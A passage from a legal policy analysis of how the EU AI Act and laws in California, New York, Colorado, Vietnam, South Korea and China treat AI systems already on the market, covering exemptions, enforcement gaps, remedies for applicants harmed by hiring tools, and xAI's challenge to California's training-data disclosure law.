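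This grace period applies only to the provider's duty to mark output. Since 2 August 2026, companies that publish a deepfake have had to disclose that it is artificial, even if they made it with an older tool that didn't yet mark its output.

A short deadline is reasonable for systems that providers run on their own servers, because providers can often add a mark to the finished output without retraining the model. In its customer guide *EU AI Act*, OpenAI describes attaching a record of origin to its files and embedding SynthID, a hidden watermark, in images and audio. The guide mentions no watermark for text, which Article 50(2) also covers, and acknowledges that people can remove the signals or lose them when editing a file. As of early December 2026, the deadline has only just passed, so it is too soon to know how many providers met it.

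Open image generators are harder to bring into compliance. A developer can add a watermark to its next version, but existing copies of the old one will still produce unmarked pictures, and users who run the software themselves can often delete the code that adds the mark. Article 111(4) requires the developer to take "the necessary steps", but it is unsettled whether updating the official download is enough.

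## What regulators and injured people can still do about an exempt system

A regulator can act against a developer that misses the deadline for marking AI-generated content, but it has far fewer rules to enforce against the provider of an exempt high-risk system. Suppose a national authority hears in 2029 that the CV-screening tool first sold in November 2027 treats older applicants unfairly. For a new tool, officials could look up the provider in the EU database, demand the technical documentation and check the logs, but they may find no database entry, documentation or logs for the exempt one.

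The lack of a duty to report serious incidents probably matters most, because a report would alert the authority to the problem. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the rules against discrimination. The provider of an exempt tool can discover such a breach and not report it. The authority then depends on journalists, researchers and complaints, but a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used AI.

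An applicant will also rarely have evidence to support a complaint about an exempt tool. Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024) lets people complain if they have grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act, so the applicant would have to allege that the exemption has ended or that the tool falls under one of the bans.

The gap is narrower for products that have their own safety laws. The manufacturer of an exempt AI medical device must still keep a technical file and report serious incidents under the EU's medical device rules. AI systems used for hiring and credit scoring have no equivalent product law.

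Lawmakers' argument for keeping registration in a closely related case also applies to existing systems. A provider whose system is meant for a sensitive use such as hiring can decide that the system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register. EDRi objected that even the authorities would not necessarily know who had exempted themselves, and the Parliament and Council kept the requirement in a reduced form. Recital 22 of the AI Omnibus calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

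Before bringing a case, the authority also has to establish whether the tool is exempt. That depends on when the provider first sold it, whether that sale was lawful and whether the design has changed since. The authority may also have to argue about the cut-off date, which Slaughter and May took to be August 2026 and most others take to be December 2027. The Act doesn't state who has to prove these points. Courts often expect a company that relies on an exception to show that it qualifies, but an authority seeking a fine normally has to prove the infringement. Most of the evidence will be in the provider's files, especially if the provider followed SRD Rechtsanwälte's advice to document the design.

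### How many systems are exempt

There is no reliable estimate of the number of exempt systems. The European Commission reports an estimate, made when it first proposed the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposal, the Commission assumed that 5% to 15% would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 business AI systems in 2023. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%.

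These figures imply between 500 and 5,800 high-risk systems for every 10,000 AI systems on the market. The upper figure assumes that all of appliedAI's unclear cases are high-risk. appliedAI's sample wasn't random, nobody knows how many AI systems are on the EU market, and only some of the high-risk ones will be exempt. Even an accurate count of exempt systems would be a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one exempt hiring tool could screen millions of applications.

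National registers don't fill the gap. The Dutch register of algorithms used by government bodies held 1,450 descriptions in June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 and Rotterdam 28, but many municipalities had published none. Ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament that year on the government website Officiële Bekendmakingen, which also acknowledges members' concerns about slow progress.

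The Dutch total includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so it isn't a count of high-risk systems. The register also covers only the public sector, where the exemption is temporary.

Data protection authorities may be better placed to find exempt systems. Most employers must keep records of how they use personal data, and those using it in risky ways must assess the risks. An authority could ask the largest employers in its country for these documents and list the hiring tools that appear in them.

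### Can regulators act against a dangerous exempt system?

The AI Act gives national authorities a procedure for systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 79*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an authority with good reason to suspect such a danger must evaluate whether the system meets all the Act's requirements. If it doesn't, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market. That measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months.

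These orders depend on a breach of the Act. The exempt hiring tool may have no risk management system and no logs, but the Act doesn't require its provider to have them. On a literal reading, the authority would find that the tool complies, so it could not order anything under Article 79.

*Article 82*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, offers a better argument. It covers a high-risk system that "complies with this Regulation" but still presents a risk, and requires the authority to make the operator remove that risk. An exempt system fits this description if it complies because no requirement applies to it. It would also be odd if a regulator could order changes to a new system that had passed every test but not to an old one that nobody had tested.

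Other parts of the Act give this reading some support. Article 111(2) restricts how the Act applies to "operators", while Articles 79 and 82 give powers to authorities. According to Recital 157, reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure exists to ensure "adequate and timely enforcement" against systems that present a risk. The recital includes systems covered by the bans or the transparency rules only if they have broken a rule, but it states no such condition for high-risk systems.

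But the authority's orders under both articles go to operators, and Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act applies the regulation to them "only if" the design of their systems changes significantly. The paragraph expressly excepts the bans, but not the powers over dangerous systems. Lawmakers could have added an exception for those powers when they rewrote the paragraph in 2026. Recital 177, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also weakens the distinction between operators and systems, because it applies the regulation to older "systems" only if they change.

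The IT-Planungsrat's *Prüfschema für die Übergangsregeln der KI-VO* (2025), a guide for public bodies from the council that coordinates government IT in Germany, takes the literal view and concludes that the Act leaves exempt high-risk systems unregulated. It calls this "somewhat strange", because less risky systems have to meet transparency duties while exempt high-risk ones have none. The guide predates the AI Omnibus, but the Omnibus kept the words "only if".

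The literal reading is probably correct for Article 79. It is less certain for Article 82, though a provider that challenged an order would have a strong case. The Commission would have to decide whether the national measure was justified, so its view would be known before the Court of Justice settled the question. An order could also end the exemption, because if removing the risk required a major redesign, the redesigned tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The provider might prefer to withdraw it.

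Authorities have a stronger legal basis when they investigate whether a system is still exempt. If they couldn't investigate this, any provider could escape supervision by claiming the exemption. The European Union's AI Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. The office can demand information, inspect business premises in the EU and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also order a company to keep relevant data and documents, which could preserve the evidence needed to compare an old version of a system with a new one. A company that defies a binding request for information can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

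### The bans apply to old systems too

The limits on Article 79 don't matter if a system falls under one of the Act's bans. The European Commission confirms that these apply no matter when a system went on the market. One ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment. If the exempt hiring tool also scored how enthusiastic candidates looked in video interviews, an authority could order the provider to withdraw it. Other countries and the Commission would have only 30 days to object, and the fine could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

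The newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers published the bans in July, so providers of existing systems had just over four months to prepare.

A provider breaks the new bans if it supplies a system intended for such material, such as a "nudification" app. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so a business that uses a poorly protected image generator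 to design furniture does not break them.

It is less clear how the bans affect a developer that released an open image generator in 2024 and has had no role in it since. It placed the system on the market before the bans existed and can't change other people's copies. The Commission's answer suggests the release date is no defence, but under Recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the developer released the system. Private individuals who use such a generator at home aren't deployers under the Act, so criminal law has to deal with them. People whose images they misuse can also rely on national laws protecting privacy and personal image.

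### A rejected applicant's options

For harm that the bans don't cover, people have to rely on other laws, each with its own rule for what already existed.

| Law | Treatment of what already existed | Does it cover a hiring tool first sold in November 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Two years to comply, until 25 May 2018 | Yes |
| EU discrimination law | No exemption for decisions made with older tools | Yes |
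| Cyber Resilience Act | Design rules exempt products sold before 11 December 2027 until substantially modified; reporting duties apply to older products too | Reporting only, if the tool is a covered product |
| New Product Liability Directive | Covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but not for a lost job |

Suppose a 56-year-old accountant in Germany applies for a job at the bank that bought the exempt tool. The tool gives her a low score, and the bank rejects her without an interview. To find out why, she can use the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, which applies to the bank's use of her data however old the tool is. She can ask for a copy of her data, and the bank normally has a month to answer.

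She has stronger rights if the bank made the decision solely by automated means. The bank must then give her meaningful information about the logic involved and, in most cases, let her contest the decision and have a person review it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit check, the Court of Justice held that this information must explain in an understandable way how the company used the person's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

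The bank may reply that a recruiter made the final decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The accountant could use the same argument if the recruiter accepted the tool's ranking, but it would probably fail if the recruiter read her CV and weighed the score against it. In that case, the AI Act's right to an explanation would have helped her. Under Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), that right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if they are not fully automated. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, calls information about the logic and factors behind a decision the minimum people need to detect mistakes and seek redress.

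She can also complain to a data protection authority, which can fine the bank up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop using the tool on applicants' data. In 2021, for example, Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check the accuracy of the system that ranked its riders and to prevent discriminatory results. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, considers that AI used in hiring must be accurate, non-discriminatory and explainable to candidates. It has also called on providers to prepare for the AI Act's requirements, but an exempt provider has no legal duty to do so.

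An order against the bank would not stop other employers from using the tool, and a fine would go to the state. To get compensation, the accountant would have to prove that a breach of the GDPR caused her damage, though the damage doesn't have to be serious. The GDPR may also become less useful to her. EDRi warned in June 2026 that a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, could narrow what counts as personal data in practice.

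Discrimination law fits the accountant's complaint better. EU law forbids employers to disadvantage applicants because of their age, sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability or sexual orientation. It also forbids apparently neutral criteria that put a group defined by one of these traits at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. She doesn't have to show that anyone intended to exclude older people. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to prove there was none.

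Finding those facts is hard, because she knows only her own result. Shortlisting rates by age would help, but an exempt tool may not have recorded them. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a 45-year-old woman of Russian origin for a software job without an interview. The Court of Justice held that EU law didn't entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a court could treat the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. A bank that can't explain how its tool works might therefore be in a worse position than one that can, so employers have a reason to demand documentation even from exempt providers.

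Timing is another obstacle. Germany's equal treatment act of 2006 gave rejected applicants two months from the rejection to make a claim. The bank has one month to answer a data request and can extend that by two more, so under a limit like that the accountant might have to claim before she learns what the tool did. The act also capped compensation for intangible harm at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway.

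Unions and equality bodies, the public agencies that promote equal treatment, can often do more than a single applicant can. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that a system Deliveroo had used to rank riders was discriminatory. The system marked riders down for missing a booked shift whatever the reason, including a strike. The court awarded €50,000 to the unions that had sued. A court can therefore rule against an algorithm without the AI Act, although Deliveroo had already stopped using this one by the time of the ruling.

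The AI Act was also meant to give equality bodies access to documentation. Under the revised Article 77, they can ask a market surveillance authority for documents produced under the Act, and the authority can obtain them from the provider. An exempt tool may have no such documents. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

### Hacked tools, defective products and ordinary mistakes

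Like the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't require manufacturers to redesign old products. But since 11 September 2026 it has required them to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The duty covers software that customers install, but a hiring tool that runs entirely in a web browser may fall outside it.

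This doesn't compensate the accountant, but it shows that lawmakers can exempt an old design and still require its maker to report harm. Shavell's argument against exempting anyone from inspections also applies to reporting. If the exempt hiring tool is a covered product, its provider must warn the authorities within a day if hackers are exploiting it, but never has to tell them that the tool unfairly rejects older applicants.

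The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. The hiring tool is recent enough to be covered, though the AI Act treats it as an existing system. The accountant's difficulty is the type of harm. The directive compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, but its recitals exclude discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim.

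Product liability law could help a patient more. Suppose an AI device that went on sale in early 2028, before the cut-off for medical devices, misses a brain haemorrhage in 2029. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the device was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The patient can also establish that presumption by showing that the device broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm. The exemption makes showing a breach harder, because the device has to meet the medical device rules but not the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

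Products sold before the new directive's cut-off remain under a 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions, and it is disputed whether standalone software counts as a product under it. Product liability law normally applies to each individual item, so a copy of an older program sold in 2028 would probably come under the new rules. The same copy could still be exempt from the AI Act's requirements, because that exemption is based on the system's type and model.

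In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases like the accountant's. It would have made it easier to claim compensation from companies whose carelessness with AI caused harm, and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

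The disclosure rule might have helped the accountant. The presumption would have helped less, because a claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to show that the provider had breached specified AI Act requirements, which don't apply to an exempt provider.

Her position would be weakest if the tool had made a mistake that affected applicants of every age, such as misreading the layout of their CVs and missing ten years of experience. She would have no discrimination claim, and product liability wouldn't cover her lost salary. Under the GDPR she could have the error corrected, and could ask for a person to review the decision if it was fully automated. But by then the bank may have hired somebody else, and to recover her lost salary she would have to prove that she would have got the job without the error.

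## How laws outside the EU treat existing AI systems

Many laws outside the EU cover existing AI systems because their duties start with a decision about a person, an accident, or the fact that a company still offers a service. The EU instead decides who is exempt by the date a system went on the market. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, including those in hiring, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, no matter when the vendor first sold the tool.

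### Colorado regulates the decision

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops many of the original duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

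These duties apply when automated technology materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. The law focuses particularly on adverse outcomes, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says include decisions that materially reduce a person's access to an opportunity or service.

Suppose a bank in Denver has used the same screening tool since 2023. The bank rejects one applicant on 30 December 2026 and another on 4 January 2027, relying heavily on the tool's score both times. Only the second applicant has rights under the new law. To use them, the applicant doesn't have to show that the bank decided solely by automated means, as the GDPR's strongest rights require.

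Colorado could cover existing tools with little added burden because it had dropped the more demanding duties for all tools. An employer can notify an applicant without rebuilding its software. This fits Huber's finding that disclosure rules seldom exempt incumbents.

The start date could still slip. Skadden notes that the attorney general must first finish writing the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could also delay it. Davis Wright Tremaine represents xAI in a similar case in California.

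### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which the National Law Review describes as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law has no general exemption for existing models, but its duties have different triggers.

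| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Trigger | Does it cover a frontier model released in 2025 and unchanged since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Having frontier models | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | An incident | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | Yes, if the developer uses it internally |
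| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No |

The framework describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Several companies had already promised to publish such documents before the law required them. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, so it can't leave an old model under the policy that applied when the model was released.

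California's incident-reporting rule also covers large models that were already on the market. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A provider whose older model has a grace period in the EU until August 2027 has had to report qualifying incidents in California since January 2026, if the model is large enough.

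California's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower than the EU's. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists unauthorised access to a model's weights as one example, but the statute counts such access only if it leads to death or injury. A model that helps an employer discriminate would not trigger a report.

Unchanged older models are exempt from the transparency report. In that report, a large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The public may therefore know a company's general policy but not how it tested a particular model from 2025.

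SB 53 doesn't define a substantial modification, so developers will have to judge for themselves whether a change qualifies, as they do in the EU. An EU provider whose change qualifies takes on every high-risk duty at once, but a Californian developer only has to publish one more report, so it has little reason to hold back an improvement.

A model can also come under the law later, because the developer's subsequent fine-tuning counts toward the training total. If a company used 0.9×10^26 operations to train a model in 2025 and fine-tunes it with another 0.2×10^26 in 2026, the total of 1.1×10^26 makes it a frontier model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it would still count as the original model.

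New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with SB 53 and let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules.

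New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Because of the word "operating", the act also applies to models released before 2027. Large developers must have a framework that covers these models, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

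A model released in June 2026 will therefore need no New York report if it stays the same. This makes little practical difference, because California already required its developer to publish a report. But the exemption does leave a gap for unchanged models released before 2026, which need no report in either state.

### AB 2013 and training data since 2022

California took a different approach to training data with AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. The law gave developers until 1 January 2026 to publish summaries of the training data for generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022. The 2022 date is eleven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the law covers nearly every chatbot and image generator in use today.

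The summary required by California's AI training disclosure law must address twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer paid for them, and when it collected the data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from a court ruling. The law has narrow exceptions for security, aviation and national defence, but none for small companies or open-weight models.

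California's AB 2013 exempts a system from before 2022 until its developer substantially modifies it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* gives the statutory definition of substantial modification, which covers any update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. This largely settles whether retraining counts, which is still disputed in the EU. California could adopt a broad definition because the developer only has to write or revise a summary.

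Old training data is harder to document than new data. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* warned that developers might have to reconstruct records for datasets they had assembled over several years. They had fifteen months to do so. AB 2013 lets developers give the size of a dataset as a range, but it has no equivalent of the European Commission's relief for older models.

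*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary describes the data for its systems together, in broad groups such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. A developer can add an old model to a summary like this with almost no work, but an artist can learn very little from it about the data used to train that particular model.

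AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. It made three constitutional arguments, and used the law's reach back to 2022 in two of them.

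xAI's first argument concerns property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that publication would destroy. It said this would be a taking in itself, much like the state seizing land.

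xAI also argued that the law fails a more flexible test from *Penn Central* (1978). Under that test, a court weighs the economic damage, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations at the time of investing. The company began developing models in early 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 only in January 2024. xAI said it had no reason to expect that California would make it reveal information that state and federal law then protected.

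The release dates in xAI's motion weaken this argument. Only Grok-1, released in November 2023, predates the bill. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, when the bill was close to passing, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 after Newsom had signed it. The company can reply that newer models may depend on data it collected in 2023. But it had no models in January 2022, so the earliest part of the period doesn't affect it.

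Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts the property claim for other reasons. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Hattingh also knows of no case in which a court has treated the disclosure of a trade secret as an outright seizure. He notes that California already requires disclosures about products such as cleaning fluids, cookware and pesticides. An AI company founded in 2023, when regulation of the industry was only beginning, could hardly assume that no regulation would follow.

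xAI's second argument is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The company cited the backward reach here too, arguing that a law meant to help consumers choose a product has no reason to cover models that consumers no longer regularly use.

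This is a reasonable objection to the consumer rationale, though it is weaker for open-weight models, which people can keep using for years. Summaries of old models can also help people who aren't choosing a product. Hattingh mentions researchers and journalists, and points out that some risks in training data may emerge only after publication.

The third argument is that the law is too vague. It doesn't define "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages".

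On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He accepted that xAI could sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found xAI's property claim too abstract, because the company had argued that differences between datasets matter to competitors without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

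Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they inform people who may use a product. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win the speech argument once both sides had produced more evidence. He rejected the vagueness argument for the time being, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

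Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not find the law constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its argument that California had relied on nothing more than "consumer curiosity", which even the lower court considered insufficient. California replied that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI still had not identified a secret it would have to publish.

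The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until it does. Developers must continue to publish summaries in the meantime.

### What the case means for laws that reach back

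No court has yet decided whether California may apply its law to systems from as far back as 2022. Judge Bernal ended his analysis of xAI's property claim after finding that the company had not identified its secrets, so he didn't have to decide what it could reasonably have expected.

California's obvious defence is that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company can avoid by not doing business there. Hattingh considers this defence much weaker for models already released, because a company can't go back and decide not to release them. A law limited to models still on offer would restore some choice, since a developer could withdraw an old model instead of disclosing. But the public would then never see summaries for withdrawn models, and an author with a copyright claim may need those summaries.

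The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) suggests that a court could rule differently for different periods. Monsanto had given the government research data to get its pesticides approved, and a later law allowed the government to use and disclose it. The Court found that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute had promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such promise, or after 1978, when Monsanto knew the new rules.

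By that reasoning, xAI has little claim over data it collected after September 2024. Its claim over older data is stronger, but xAI relies on general trade secret law, and California never made AI developers a specific promise like the one Monsanto received. On the other hand, Monsanto chose to hand over its data in exchange for approval, and xAI made no such bargain when it released Grok-1.

xAI also cites *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law as applied to a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965. Congress had ordered it in 1992 to help pay for retired miners' health care, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Posting a summary of old datasets is a far lighter burden, unless it really does destroy a valuable secret. The justices also disagreed about their reasons, which makes the case an uncertain guide.

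A victory for xAI on free speech would have much wider effects, because that argument doesn't depend on a model's age. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that xAI's reasoning could also threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports similar concerns among legal experts. Hattingh thinks the trade secret argument threatens those two laws less, because they let companies withhold trade secrets and because they address risks to life.

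The lawsuit's implications for retroactive laws should not worry lawmakers who want to require incident reports or new safeguards for existing systems. A duty to report an accident that happens next year applies to a future event, even if the model is old. The constitutional difficulty is greatest where a law makes a company disclose information it created when it had reason to think it could keep that information secret.

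### Vietnam, South Korea and China

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, gives systems already operating in health care, education and finance an 18-month grace period, until 1 September 2027. All other existing systems have 12 months, until 1 March 2027. A hospital's diagnostic system therefore gets six months more than a shop's hiring tool, although its mistakes can do more harm. The extra time may be justified if hospitals, schools and banks need longer to test and replace systems safely.

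Vietnamese authorities can also order the suspension or termination of an existing system during the grace period if they find that it risks causing serious harm. Most operators can continue while they prepare to comply. The EU left open whether regulators can act against a dangerous system that is exempt.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and has no general exemption for services launched earlier. A company that has run a chatbot since 2023 must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, just as a new competitor must. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage risks and provide human oversight.

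The science ministry announced instead that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. The duty already applies, and the delay in enforcing it benefits old and new services equally. Even after the delay, the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so a large company will probably worry more about its reputation or an order to correct the problem.

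China's rules apply to services already running because they regulate the act of providing a service. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, about six months after the government published them. Since then, providers have had to add visible labels to certain synthetic content and hidden labels to file metadata, regardless of when they launched the service. Platforms must also check users' uploads for signs of AI, but they can easily miss a picture that was made before the measures took effect and has no metadata.

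China's registration rules also cover existing services. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. The first public list, in August 2022, included algorithms from Taobao and Douyin, which had operated for years. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023 and require a security assessment for public services that can influence public opinion. Companies must also update their registration when the details change, so the Chinese authorities have a record of existing services that EU authorities will lack for exempt systems.

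China treats old and new services almost the same, but part of the purpose of its approach is to control political content. Other countries could use the same trigger without adopting that purpose. For example, a register of existing hiring tools would need only the provider's name, the tool's intended use and the date of its last major change.

### Bills in the US Congress

The US Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, and two prominent bills before it in 2026 would not exempt models that have already been released. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. As introduced, the bill has no grandfather clause, and its ban appears to cover continued access to a model already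 on the market.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin the same month, would let people sue developers for harm from defective AI products. It would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment, even if the conduct or harm occurred earlier, so it would reach further back than the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

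The federal government could also remove existing systems' duties under state law by overriding that law. Skadden reports that the US attorney general was told to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and some members of Congress want to override those laws by statute. If either effort succeeded against SB 53, for instance, developers would no longer have to report incidents to California for any model, old or new.

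### The rules compared

The table covers the main rule in each law. For the EU, it shows only high-risk systems in private use.

| Jurisdiction and law | Cut-off date | What is exempt | For how long | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Existing systems, from all duties except the bans | No limit | A significant change in design |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Models already deployed, from the transparency report only | No limit | A substantial modification |
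| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Models already deployed, from the transparency report only | No limit | A substantial modification |
| California, AB 2013 | 1 January 2022 | Systems released earlier, from the training data summary | No limit | A substantial modification |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Decisions made earlier, but no tools | No limit | Nothing, but each later decision is covered |
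| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | 1 March 2026 | Systems already in operation | 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance | The deadline, or earlier an order to stop |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None | Nothing, though the ministry has postponed fines | Fines postponed until at least January 2027 | Not applicable |
| China, labelling and registration rules | None | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

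## Training data summaries in the year before fines were possible

From 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model had to publish a summary of its training data, but the European Commission could not fine providers for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. The summaries are public, so outsiders can check who published one and when. This makes the year in between a useful test of what developers do without penalties, though an imperfect one because every provider knew when fines would become possible.

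### What a summary must contain

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Providers must fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), before they place the model on the EU market.

The form has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, and states in broad bands how much text, images, audio and video it used. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The second part covers the sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, web pages, users' data, and AI-generated text or images. The provider must name the large public datasets and its web crawlers, and summarise the top 10% of web domains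 by the amount of content it took from them. In the third part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and removed illegal content.

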